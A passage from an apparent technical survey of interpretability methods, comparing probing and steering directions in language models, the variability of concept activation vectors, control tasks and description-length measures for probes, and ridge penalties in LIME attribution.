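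A pattern should steer a model better than a filter because it resembles real differences between activations, while a filter partly serves to cancel noise. This is a reason to steer with Δμ, although the network may not use everything in it.

### Probing and steering favour different penalties

Sadeghi and Becker's *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tests this on instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They computed 13 members of the regularized family and the difference of means for the truthfulness of answers to quiz questions and the sentiment of restaurant and shop reviews. They measured probing performance by AUROC on held-out texts. They measured the steering effect for truthfulness by the change in the log-probability of the true answer relative to the best false one, and for sentiment by the change in the odds of positive words relative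 to negative ones.

A stronger push usually has a larger effect, so comparing directions at equal vector length could favour those that disturb the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore set the strength of each push so that all of them had the same side effect, then compared the directions' steering effects. They measured the side effect as the change in the model's next-word predictions on 200 neutral sentences, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

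Probing worked best when λ was near τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. The AUROC there was 0.96 to 0.98, and it fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best with penalties between 10τ and 316τ. The table gives the steering effect relative to that of Δμ:

| Concept | Model | λ = τ | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
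| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 |

They repeated the comparison at ten layers of each model, for a total of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For each combination, they found the range of penalties that did about as well as the best one, once for probing and once for steering. In 59 combinations, the steering range lay closer to the difference of means than the probing range did, and in 55 of these the two ranges did not overlap. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where the difference of means did not steer the model towards truthful answers. Neighbouring layers of one model are not independent, so this is strong evidence about these three models and two concepts, but weaker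 evidence about others.

The size of the effect fits the geometry. Near λ = τ, the direction had a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with Δμ, and at the same side effect it could be pushed 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard as Δμ. If only the component along Δμ affects behaviour, such a direction should steer about a third to two thirds as well as Δμ. Predictions made this way correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 or more in all six cases, but they were too low for Gemma and partly for sentiment.

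Results from Gemma also show that a probe that classifies poorly can steer the model. The difference of means had an AUROC of only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, but adding it to the activations still changed the model's behaviour. By contrast, the least-squares probes of Emneby and colleagues had low prediction error but almost no steering effect.

The exact penalty that steers best is much less certain. For sentiment, an intermediate direction chosen on one half of the held-out data steered 27% to 56% more strongly than Δμ on the other half. But Sadeghi and Becker had fitted the directions on up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and a short closing phrase. When they fitted the directions on the steering prompts instead, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen. For truthfulness, an intermediate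 direction had a clear advantage at several layers but not at the main one. Anyone steering a model should therefore start from Δμ and test a few large penalties on their own prompts.

Penalties also need to be set relative to the average variance τ, which was about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. In this formula, λ = 1 would be about 100τ in Llama, a value at which the direction steers like the difference of means, but less than a thousandth of τ in Gemma.

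### How trained probes can differ

Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions for all their truthfulness and sentiment probes with the closed formula instead of training them. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, logistic regression on unlimited data finds the Fisher direction. But they had only about 1,000 reviews and 2,900 answers for several thousand dimensions, and with so few examples the two methods give different directions. As its penalty approaches zero, a trained logistic probe approaches the maximum-margin direction, while the closed formula approaches the part of Δμ along which the training examples within each class do not vary. All training examples of a class have the same score along that part, so it separates the training data perfectly whether or not it works on new data.

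These differences matter most when the penalty is small. A trained probe with a substantial penalty should behave more like the regularized discriminant. Shafran and Geva's finding that mean differences influenced outputs more than trained probes did is consistent with this. Nobody has yet repeated the comparison for trained logistic probes across the whole range of penalties while holding the side effect fixed.

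### Concept activation vectors and random examples

The two classes need not be opposites. A *concept activation vector* (CAV) is a direction that separates examples of a concept, such as images of stripes, from random examples. Kim and colleagues introduced it in 2018 as part of a method called TCAV, which measures how a concept influences a classifier's prediction:

1. Record activations at one layer for n concept examples and N random ones.
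2. Fit a linear classifier to separate them. Its weight vector is the CAV.
3. For every input of a class, such as every zebra image, compute how fast the score for "zebra" rises as the activation moves along the CAV. This slope is the input's *concept sensitivity*.
4. Report the share of inputs with positive sensitivity. This share is the *TCAV score*.

A score near 1 suggests that stripes make the network more confident in "zebra", while a score near 0.5 indicates no consistent effect.

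Different random examples give a different CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, measure this variability as the sum of the variances of the CAV's entries. If the CAV is a difference of means and the concept examples stay fixed, it varies only through the mean of the N random examples, so its variance is the variance of one random example divided by N. Wenkmann and Garreau prove the same 1/N rate for penalized logistic regression and the hinge loss under some regularity conditions. Ten times as many random examples should therefore reduce the variance by a factor of ten.

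Their equation for the limit also shows which direction a logistic CAV converges to. Suppose that the random activations are normally distributed with mean m and covariance Σ, and that the n concept examples have mean x̄. Solving the equation for this case gives

(Σ + (λ/n)I)⁻¹(x̄ − m)

This is the regularized discriminant again, with the covariance of the random examples in place of Σ_W. The penalty is divided by the number of concept examples, often only about 50, so adding random examples reduces the scatter around this direction without weakening the penalty's effect. The result holds only with many more random examples than dimensions, which researchers rarely have for large models.

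Wenkmann and Garreau tested the rate on image, text, tabular and multimodal data, with N between 10 and 300, and fitted curves of the form a/N + b. The constant b is the variability that extra random examples would not remove. For one layer of the image classifier ResNet-50, the curves imply:

| Method | Fitted curve | At N = 10 | At N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 7.24/N + 0.011 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
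| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.100 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| SVM trained by SGD | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

Using thirty times as many examples reduced the variability about 21-fold for the difference of means, sevenfold for logistic regression and only by about a third for the SVM. The theorem describes the exact minimum of the loss, but SGD may stop at a different point on each run. This would explain the large constant for the SVM, although the experiment does not isolate this cause.

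### Why the TCAV score can stay noisy

Using more random examples also stabilizes the concept sensitivities, since each sensitivity is a weighted sum of the CAV's entries. But in many of the experiments, the variance of the TCAV score fell at first and then levelled off.

This happens because the score is the fraction of inputs with positive sensitivity. If an input's sensitivity is exactly zero for the limiting CAV, then with finite N it falls randomly on either side of zero. Its spread shrinks as N grows, but it is still positive in about half of all runs. All inputs in a run share the same CAV, so many of these borderline signs can flip together. If 20% of the zebra images are borderline and all flip the same way, the score changes by 0.2 between runs, however large N is.

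Only inputs with a limiting sensitivity of exactly zero behave this way however many random examples are used. Inputs with a limit close to zero settle eventually, but the spread shrinks as 1/√N, so a limit ten times closer to zero requires 100 times as many random examples. The variance can therefore appear to plateau over any practical range of N. For one layer of a BERT sentiment classifier with logistic CAVs, the fitted curve levels off at a variance of 0.023, which is a standard deviation of 0.15 for a score between 0 and 1, enough to make a clear effect disappear.

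For a stable CAV, such as one used for steering, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means with as many random examples as the budget allows. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend splitting the random examples into several sets of modest size, fitting a CAV to each and averaging the scores. The variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of sets.

Splitting the random examples into smaller runs can bias the score in a way that the variance does not show. Suppose an input's limiting sensitivity is positive and equals one standard deviation of its spread at N = 100. The input then counts as positive in 84% of runs with 100 random examples, but in practically all runs with 2,000. Averaging 20 runs of 100 therefore gives a stable estimate of a score that is closer to 0.5 than the score from a single run of 2,000. Reporting how many inputs change sign between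 runs would show how much of the score depends on borderline inputs.

The number of examples needed also depends on the fitting procedure. On tabular data, Wenkmann and Garreau found that a stronger penalty made CAVs more stable, and that the normalization and optimizer changed the variance of the sensitivities. Random initialization had little effect. They conclude that stability depends on the solver, penalty, normalization and stopping rule, so researchers should recalculate the number of examples needed for each new setup.

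Stability alone doesn't show that a CAV is right, because a large enough penalty makes almost any fitted direction stable. Wenkmann and Garreau also describe the CAVs from different methods as very similar, but in the language models Sadeghi and Becker studied, the best probes were more than 60° away from the difference of means.

### Stable accuracy is not a stable direction

Researchers often check a probe's robustness by refitting it with several penalties and comparing the accuracies. Similar accuracies do not necessarily show that the probe has found a robust direction. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained logistic probes to predict whether seven language models would answer trivia questions incorrectly. Varying the penalty over a 10,000-fold range changed the AUROC by at most 0.8%. They concluded that the "hallucination direction is a robust linear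 feature".

But they report no comparison of the directions themselves, so the result only shows that detection was stable. Two directions can be far apart and still detect about equally well. Suppose the class means differ by 2 in one coordinate with standard deviation 1, and by 0.05 in another with standard deviation 0.1, and the coordinates are uncorrelated. The Fisher weights are (2, 5) and the difference of means is (2, 0.05). Their AUROCs are 0.928 and 0.921, a difference of less than 0.8%, yet the directions are 67° apart. Within each class, their scores have a correlation of 0.97, so the choice between them hardly affects detection.

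The same thing happened in Llama. Increasing the penalty from τ to 10τ lowered the AUROC for truthfulness by only 0.0065 but raised the steering effect from 21% to 74% of the effect produced by the difference of means.

Accuracy would be a better guide to the true direction if activations varied equally in all directions, as the theoretical analysis in *RAPTOR* assumes. Held-out accuracy would then depend only on the angle between the probe and the true direction, so the most accurate probe would also be the best aligned. Even then, when detection is weak, a large rotation of the probe lowers its score only slightly. Roy and colleagues' best AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.67. For normally distributed classes with equal variance in all directions, rotating an optimal probe with that AUROC by about 18° would lower its AUROC by 0.008.

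Their probes may still have been stable. Before fitting, they reduced the activations to the 97 to 184 principal components that held 95% of the variance, which removed most of the low-variance directions. The penalties they tried may also have all been too weak, or all too strong, to change the direction much on their activations. Computing the cosines between the fitted weight vectors would show whether the direction was stable, and takes very little compute.

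Their steering experiment does not test the logistic direction either. The hallucination vector they added to the activations was the difference of class means within the retained components, which does not depend on the logistic penalty. Adding it corrected none of the wrong answers in any of the seven models, but they steered at only one position and required a correct final answer, which is a much harder test than the change in log-probability that Sadeghi and Becker measured.

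A paper that interprets a direction should therefore report both the angles between probes fitted with different penalties and the correlations between their scores on held-out data. If the scores are highly correlated but the angles are wide, one probe can replace another for detection, but their directions can't be treated as the same explanation. Even an intervention test may leave several candidate directions, because different vectors can steer a model equally well.

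## Limiting a probe's capacity and checking it with random labels

The probes described so far were linear. Many researchers train probes with one or two hidden layers, because a network may store a property in a nonlinear form. But a larger probe can memorize more of its training labels. If it tags nouns and verbs correctly, the activations may already separate the two classes, or they may only identify each word while the probe has memorized which words are nouns.

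A probe can memorize its training labels because activations usually retain most of the input. The blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* gives the example of training a network to classify a camera's pictures, which nobody takes as evidence that the camera has learned to classify images.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how much a probe can memorize. For part-of-speech tagging, their *control task* works as follows:

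1. List every distinct word in the corpus and draw a random tag for each from the 45 real tags, with common tags drawn more often.
2. Replace the real tag of every occurrence with the word's random tag. "Run" then has the same tag whether it is a noun or a verb in the sentence.
3. Train a new probe on the random tags, with the same architecture and settings as the original.
4. Subtract its accuracy on held-out sentences from the original probe's accuracy on real tags. The difference is the *selectivity*.

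No network can have learned the random tags in advance, so the new probe has to memorize the tag for each word. It can do this for any word in its training sentences, but it can only guess for other words.

Hewitt and Liang used the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers on top of word vectors that ignore context. The results below are percentages for the first recurrent layer. Dropout randomly sets some of a probe's inputs and hidden units to zero during training.

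| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, 40% dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 40% dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

(The caption of their results gives 10 units for the last probe, while their text gives 45.)

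The hidden layer adds 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so its small advantage on the real tags could easily come from memorizing. The nonlinear probe was better than the linear probe at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", but it often labelled singular names that end in s, such as "Dataproducts", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined separate signs of being a name and being plural, which a linear probe is less able to do.

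Selectivity is hard to compare across tasks. The control task for predicting each word's parent in the parse tree assigns every word one of only three rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real parents and 93.0% on the random rules, a selectivity of −0.7. The random rules may be easier than parsing, so this result doesn't show that ELMo contains no syntax.

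### Which limits reduce memorizing

Hewitt and Liang tried to limit probes' capacity by reducing the rank or the number of hidden units, training on fewer sentences, applying weight decay or dropout, and stopping training early. Limiting rank or hidden units worked best for tagging. Training on fewer sentences also made the tagging probes more selective, but it made the parse-tree probes much less accurate. Weight decay helped at the right strength, which was hard to know in advance. Dropout made the linear probes more selective but not the nonlinear taggers. Early stopping had little effect on tagging but helped the nonlinear parse-tree probes.

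The failure of early stopping is less surprising given how much data even the shortest run covered. The default limit of 100,000 steps was about 40 epochs, so the shortest run, at 1,500 steps, covered more than half an epoch, or over half a million words. By then the probe had seen every common word many times. Accuracy counts every occurrence, so memorizing the common words is enough to get a high score.

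Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, reached a different conclusion about when to stop training. They probed multilingual BERT for parts of speech in English, French and Spanish. Stopping before 24,000 steps could make their probes worse by the selectivity criterion, and training longer brought little improvement. The two findings may be compatible, because Zhu and Rudzicz used learning rates of 0.0001 or less. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so 24,000 steps at 0.0001 can move it about as far as 2,400 steps at 0.001. Voita and Titov (2020), who built on Hewitt and Liang's code in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, used a learning rate of 0.001. If Hewitt and Liang used it too, nearly all of their stopping times were past the equivalent point at which Zhu and Rudzicz's probes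 had largely stopped improving.

Recommendations on weight decay differ mostly in how strong it should be. Zhu and Rudzicz recommend a small value such as 0.01, while Hewitt and Liang chose 0.01 for one parse-tree probe and 0.1 for another. Zhu and Rudzicz also found that the smallest probe isn't always the most selective. Without weight decay, a probe with a hidden layer of 40 units did better than one with no hidden layer.

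Zhu and Rudzicz ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by selectivity, once as a difference in accuracy and once as a difference in loss. The rank correlation between the two was 0.13 for English and 0.06 for French and Spanish. These correlations are close to zero, so two researchers with the same control task could choose very different probes if one subtracts accuracies and the other subtracts losses. Rankings by random labels and by randomized activations correlate about as weakly (0.09 to 0.16), but Zhu and Rudzicz treat the first figures as a strong baseline and conclude from the similarity that the two controls are nearly equivalent.

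### Probes with factored matrices

Hewitt and Liang limit the rank of a linear probe by writing its matrix as A = LR and training L and R. For 45 tags and ELMo's 1,024 dimensions, a rank limit of 10 makes L a 45 × 10 matrix and R a 10 × 1,024 matrix. Their paper gives the default as "rank-1000", although A has only 45 rows, so its rank cannot exceed 45. Read literally, the default linear probe is also a product LR, with an inner dimension of 1,000, and is therefore a deep linear network with two factors.

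That would matter to anyone who reuses Hewitt and Liang's numbers. A single 45 × 1,024 matrix has 46,080 trainable numbers, while the two factors together have 1,069,000. Both versions can express the same functions, so they have the same capacity in the usual sense. But gradient descent from small weights favours low rank when it trains factors, and weight decay also acts differently on them, as shown earlier. How much this changed the published selectivities is unknown, because Hewitt and Liang trained with Adam instead of gradient descent.

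An inner size of 45 already permits every possible matrix A, so any difference in selectivity between inner sizes of 45 and 1,000 must come from the fitting procedure. A researcher could test for this by reporting selectivity for both sizes and for a probe that trains A directly.

The *structural probe* also uses a factored matrix. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether distances between activations match distances in a parse tree. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is one edge away from "was", while "store" is four edges away. The probe computes the distance between two words with activations h and h′ as

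‖B(h − h′)‖² = (h − h′)ᵀA(h − h′), where A = BᵀB

Training adjusts B until these distances approximate the edge counts. The predicted parse is the tree that connects the words with the smallest total distance. Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for ELMo and BERT but not for their baselines.

The distances do not determine B, because replacing B with QB, for any rotation Q, leaves A and every distance the same. Interpreting a single row of B as a syntactic feature is therefore a mistake. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) interprets the space that all the rows span, which it calls the syntactic subspace. This is safer because rotating B does not change that space.

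The factorization may also affect how many dimensions the syntax appears to occupy. The matrix A stretches space along perpendicular axes, and its eigenvalue for each axis is the square of B's stretch along it. If the gradient has the same axes, gradient flow on B makes each eigenvalue grow in proportion to its current size, as with weights written as squares. If B starts small, a few eigenvalues can grow large enough to fit the distances while the others are still small. Finding a few large eigenvalues in a structural probe is therefore weak evidence that the network stores syntax in a few dimensions.

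Fitting A directly would separate the two explanations. The predicted distance is linear in A, so the absolute error is convex in A, and a researcher can keep A free of negative eigenvalues by setting any that appear to zero after each step. If the solution again has few large eigenvalues, the factorization is not the cause.

Explicitly limiting a probe's rank can show how many dimensions are enough to read a property. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry* (2021) trained rank-limited probes and concluded that language models encode linguistic categories in low-dimensional spaces. If a rank-10 probe reaches 97.0%, ten dimensions are enough to read the tags almost as well as all 1,024, regardless of how the optimizer found them. But other sets of ten dimensions might do equally well.

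### Random labels also depend on the network

Random-label accuracy depends on both the probe and the network. The probe has to learn the random tag assigned to each word, and it can recognize the word only if the activations identify it. Hewitt and Liang describe control tasks as learnable only by the probe itself, but this is true only of the random tags.

A formula from Zhu and Rudzicz shows where the network enters. The expected loss of a probe is

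loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

Here H(T) is the uncertainty of the labels T, I(T; R) is the information that the activations R contain about them, and KL is the probe's shortfall from the best possible prediction. With random labels C, selectivity in terms of loss becomes

[I(T; R) − I(C; R)] + [KL for C − KL for T] + a constant

Zhu and Rudzicz treat I(C; R) as a constant because they take random labels to be independent of the activations. That would be true if each occurrence of a word had its own random label, but in Hewitt and Liang's control task, every occurrence of a word has the same label. Activations that identify the word therefore determine C, and selectivity can rise simply because words are harder to identify.

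Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, demonstrated the dependence in GPT-2. In place of an external probe, they trained a prefix, a set of vectors placed before the input that leads the unchanged model to output the label as its next token. They compared it with ordinary probes, and repeated the random-label test on a GPT-2 with randomly reset weights:

| Method | Real tags | Random tags | Random tags, reset GPT-2 |
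|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.3% | 74.5% | 7.7% |
| Two-layer probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 45.7% |
| Logistic regression | 89.6% | 48.8% | 35.8% |

Always guessing the most common random tag would score 6.6%. The prefix has the lowest selectivity of the methods, at 19.8 points against 40.8 for logistic regression. But the prefix learns almost nothing on the reset network, so most of its success with random tags must come from GPT-2's trained weights. Li and colleagues conclude that random-label accuracy does not measure the probe alone.

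The objection has less force when a researcher compares two external probes on the same activations, since both have the same information about the words. It matters much more for comparisons between networks or layers. The default linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags with ELMo's first layer and 96.6% with its second, but selectivity reverses that ranking, rising from 26.0 to 31.4 because random-tag accuracy fell from 71.2% to 65.2%. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may do better in tagging only because it makes words easier to identify. Their evidence is consistent with that but doesn't establish it, and *Designing and Interpreting Probes* says that the result "merely reopens the question".

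### Description length

Voita and Titov measure how much effort it takes to learn the labels. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label probability p, an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits to send that label. Bob does not have the trained probe, though, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

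Their *online code* accounts for this indirectly. Alice sends a small first block of labels uncompressed. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on that block, with the same settings and seed, and use them to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process until Bob has all the labels.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels and two networks, and a probe trained on either network's activations eventually gives every correct label a probability of 0.99. The probe needs 100 examples to reach that level with the first network and 500 with the second, and does no better than chance until then. Encoding the labels takes 100 + 900 × 0.0145 ≈ 113 bits with the first network and 500 + 500 × 0.0145 ≈ 507 bits with the second, although the final accuracy is the same.

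Voita and Titov's *variational code* explicitly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and training with it removes unneeded units. On ELMo's first layer, a probe that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each kept 55 and 35 units in those layers for real tags, and 272 and 260 for random ones. The variational and online codes gave similar results, although they account for the probe's complexity in different ways.

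Codelength was much more stable than accuracy. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, whether real or random tags had the higher accuracy varied across ten probe sizes, but the real tags always had the shorter code. For real tags, the first recurrent layer had higher accuracy than the second with one seed (97.48% to 97.31%) and lower accuracy with another (97.38% to 97.48%), but it had the shorter code with all five seeds.

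This brings the ranking of ELMo's layers back to where it was before control tasks:

| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, linear probe | 97.2% | 96.6% | Layer 1 |
| Selectivity, linear probe | 26.0 | 31.4 | Layer 2 |
| Codelength, real tags | 85 kilobits | 103 kilobits | Layer 1 |
| Codelength, random minus real tags | 385 kilobits | 509 kilobits | Layer 2 |

The last row subtracts Voita and Titov's variational codelengths (470 and 612 kilobits for the random tags) in the same way that selectivity subtracts accuracies. It also favours the second layer, so the disagreement comes from subtracting the random-label result, whether the results are accuracies or codelengths. The codelength for real tags is the better measure of how easily a probe can read parts of speech. Neither measure isolates the part of the tagging that does not rely on word identity.

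Codelength still depends on the fitting procedure. Voita and Titov's ten settings varied the number and size of hidden layers, but all used Adam with the same learning rate. Dividing one coordinate of the activations by 100 removes no information, yet a probe trained by gradient descent would take far longer to use that coordinate, and the online code would probably become longer. A short code therefore partly reflects whether the property lies along high-variance directions. This is useful to know about a representation, but other networks might store the same information at a different scale.

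### Control tasks in recent work

Current guidance still includes these checks. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues ask researchers to report control-task baselines, use the least expressive probe that suffices, and repeat the fit across seeds and data splits. They also recommend considering description length. *Holmes*, a benchmark of what language models encode about grammar and meaning, uses control tasks to check its linear probes.

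Structural probes are also still used. *Derivational Probing* (2025) applies them layer by layer to study how language models build up syntactic structure. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) standardizes the activations, then trains B with 64 rows, using Adam at a learning rate of 0.001 for up to 100 epochs. Because the researchers set the 64-row limit themselves, the probe cannot show that syntax needs at most 64 dimensions. Standardizing the activations and using Adam can also affect which subspace the probe finds, for the reasons given in the earlier sections.

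Control tasks are harder to construct for the properties that many newer probes target, such as whether a statement is true. Barez and colleagues describe a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. If every statement gets its own random label, a probe of any size will score about 50% on new statements, because memorizing the training labels doesn't help it predict new ones. The score therefore doesn't measure the probe's capacity. The random labels have to be attached to something that appears in both the training and test data, such as the topic, the person mentioned or the sentence template. For example, a researcher could randomly label each topic true or false and test how well the probe predicts those labels on new statements about the same topics. A high score would mean that the probe can memorize topics, and that the real test should use topics absent from training.

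The birth-year probes have the same difficulty. If the test set contains only new people, memorizing random years for the names in the training set would not help a probe predict the test years, so a control task would detect no memorizing. The least-squares probe in the hidden Markov network predicted well but had almost no effect under intervention, and it too would probably have passed any reasonable check for memorizing.

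Selectivity doesn't detect this kind of failure because the random-label probe is a separate fit with its own weights. Its accuracy depends on the activations, the type of probe and the training procedure, but not on the direction the researcher proposes for the real property. Within one procedure, ranking candidate directions by selectivity is therefore the same as ranking them by accuracy. In the earlier example of two duplicate units, the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) predict the property equally well, so selectivity gives no reason to prefer any of them.

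## Fitting a regression that attributes outputs to inputs, context or training data

In an attribution regression, the researcher chooses which pieces of the input, context or training set to remove and how often. Every piece can therefore vary as much as the fit needs, whereas a probe can only use the variation already in the activations. But each removal requires another run of the network, or even a new training run, so researchers use few removals and rely on sample weights, penalties and selection rules, which can determine the result.

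### How LIME scores the parts of an image

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains one prediction at a time. With the default settings in LIME's documentation, the image version works as follows:

1. Divide the image into segments, which are small patches of similar colour.
2. Make 1,000 altered copies. In each, every segment has a 50% chance of being replaced by its average colour.
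3. Run the network on every copy and record the probability of the class in question.
4. Give each copy a sample weight of exp(−D²/(2σ²)), where D is its distance from the original and σ is the *kernel width*, 0.25.
5. Fit a weighted ridge regression with a penalty of 1, which predicts the probability from the segments that are present.

Each segment's coefficient is its score, and the user usually sees the five segments with the largest positive scores.

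### Two analyses of the default penalty

Tan, Tian and Li (2023) argue in *GLIME* that the penalty outweighs the data. In their formula, a copy with s segments removed has a sample weight of exp(−s/σ²). With σ = 0.25, a copy missing 10 of an image's 20 segments has a weight of exp(−160), or about 10⁻⁷⁰. Removing just one segment lowers the weight to about 10⁻⁷, and only about one random copy in 50,000 has one or none removed. The weighted errors are tiny whatever the coefficients are, so the regression minimizes the penalty by setting the coefficients close to zero.

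Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, leave the penalty out of their analysis, reasoning that the errors are summed over 1,000 copies and the penalty over only about 100 segments. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, also derive the coefficients for tables from least squares without a penalty. Experiments in both papers tested the predictions, and the image predictions closely matched runs of LIME with the penalty left at 1.

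The two analyses use different distances. The LIME library's code uses cosine distance for images. For a copy that keeps a fraction m of the segments, this distance is 1 − √m, however many segments there are. When half remain, D is 0.293 and the weight is exp(−0.0858/0.125) ≈ 0.50. Tan and colleagues used Euclidean distance, whose square is the number of removed segments. Their formula also lacks the factor of 2 in the library's kernel, but this makes no practical difference:

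| Segments removed (of 20) | GLIME's formula | Library, Euclidean distance | Library, default cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0003 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 10⁻³⁵ | 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.87 |
| 10 | 10⁻⁷⁰ | 10⁻³⁵ | 0.50 |
| 15 | 10⁻¹⁰⁴ | 10⁻⁵² | 0.14 |

The ridge penalty λ shrinks each coefficient to about S/(S + λ) of its least-squares value, because the indicators are nearly uncorrelated. Here S is the weighted sum, over all copies, of the squared deviations of one segment's indicator from its mean. An indicator that equals 1 half the time has a variance of ¼, so the default settings for images give S ≈ 1,000 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 125. For tables, LIME by default divides each numerical column into four ranges and draws 5,000 samples. Its kernel width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, which gives a typical sample a weight of about 0.51.

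| Setting | S | Share of the coefficient left at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Images, default | 125 | 99.2% |
| Tables, default | 480 | 99.8% |
| Images, Euclidean distance, width 0.25 | almost always below 10⁻¹⁰ | practically none |

The analyses by Garreau and his co-authors therefore describe the software as most people run it. The problem that Tan and colleagues found still affects anyone who changes the distance but keeps the width. There is a good reason to change the distance, because the original LIME paper recommended Euclidean distance for images, according to SLDS-LMU's *LIME and Neighborhood*, a chapter of an online textbook. Tan and colleagues used Euclidean distance for the same reason.

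They also measured the resulting instability by running LIME with ten random seeds on 100 ImageNet images and comparing the 20 highest-scoring segments. Even with more than 2,000 copies per image, the average overlap between two lists was about 0.4 of their union, or roughly 11 shared segments out of 20. The lists differ because, when the penalty dominates, each coefficient is proportional to the weighted covariance between its indicator and the output, and the copy closest to the original supplies nearly all of that covariance. Among 1,000 copies of a 20-segment image, the closest typically lacks three segments. These three get about the same score, and the random seed determines which three they are.

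Tan and colleagues' remedy, GLIME-Binomial, draws copies near the original more often and weights all copies equally. In their tests, 200 to 400 samples were enough for stable explanations at a width of 0.25. But at that width, their formula keeps each segment with a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁶), or about 0.9999999. Under this formula, 2,000 samples of a 20-segment image would almost always be 2,000 unaltered copies, so the explanation would be perfectly stable but wouldn't show which segments matter. The reported overlap is highest at this width, at 0.998 with 1,024 samples, compared with 0.725 at a width of 1. Their code may not follow the formula exactly, but high stability at a width of 0.25 is weak evidence that the method found the right segments.

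Other packages have different defaults. Xplique uses a ridge penalty of 2, Euclidean distance, a width of 45 and only 150 samples. If it measures distance between masks, nearly all samples get the same weight, S is about 37, and the penalty shrinks the coefficients by about 5%. Interpreto, a package for language models, uses cosine distance and 100 samples, so a 200-word prompt has twice as many unknowns as equations. A paper that reports using "LIME with default settings" therefore needs to name the package.

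### Whether exact outputs need a penalty

Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, argue that LIME should have no ridge penalty. Ridge helps when measurement noise makes many coefficients plausible, but a model's outputs normally have no such noise, because the same input gives the same output. In their example with one input variable, a penalty of 1 flattened the fitted line at small kernel widths, and removing the penalty gave a much better local fit. The flattening is the same effect as in GLIME, where a small width makes S small, so S/(S + λ) is far below one.

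The penalty does nothing useful in that example, but one variable and many samples is the easiest case. Even when the network's outputs are exact, a linear surrogate leaves residuals because the network's response to removals is rarely additive. Different random copies give different residuals, so with LIME's image defaults, each coefficient varies between seeds by about 0.07 times the standard deviation of the residuals. If the residuals are typically 0.2, two segments whose scores differ by 0.01 can easily swap ranks.

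The residuals matter much more when there are only slightly more samples than segments. The formula used earlier for the birth-year probes gives an error on new samples of n/(n − p) times the residual variance, for n samples and p fitted numbers. With 100 segments and an intercept, this factor is 1.1 for 1,000 samples and 12 for 110 samples. A moderate penalty would help in the second case, even though every output is exact.

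When there are fewer samples than pieces, removing the penalty does not recover the pieces' true effects, even if the network is perfectly additive. With the 98 sentences and 32 ablations from *ContextCite*, suppose one sentence raises the log-odds of the answer by 1 and the others do nothing. The minimum-norm fit, which ridge approaches as its penalty goes to zero, gives that sentence a score of about 31/98 ≈ 0.32 on average. The others get random scores of about ±0.05, so the important sentence still stands out. But if 20 sentences each contribute 1, the random scores grow to about ±0.2, and several irrelevant sentences will score above the average relevant one.

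Collinearity, where some indicators nearly determine others, is another problem. Using many independent random masks prevents it, but sample weights can bring it back by leaving only a few masked copies with much influence on the fit. Tan and colleagues found that removing LIME's penalty at small kernel widths made it only modestly more stable, because the weighted regression had too few effective equations. In that setting, the fit is unreliable with or without a penalty, and the remedy is to change the weights or the sampling.

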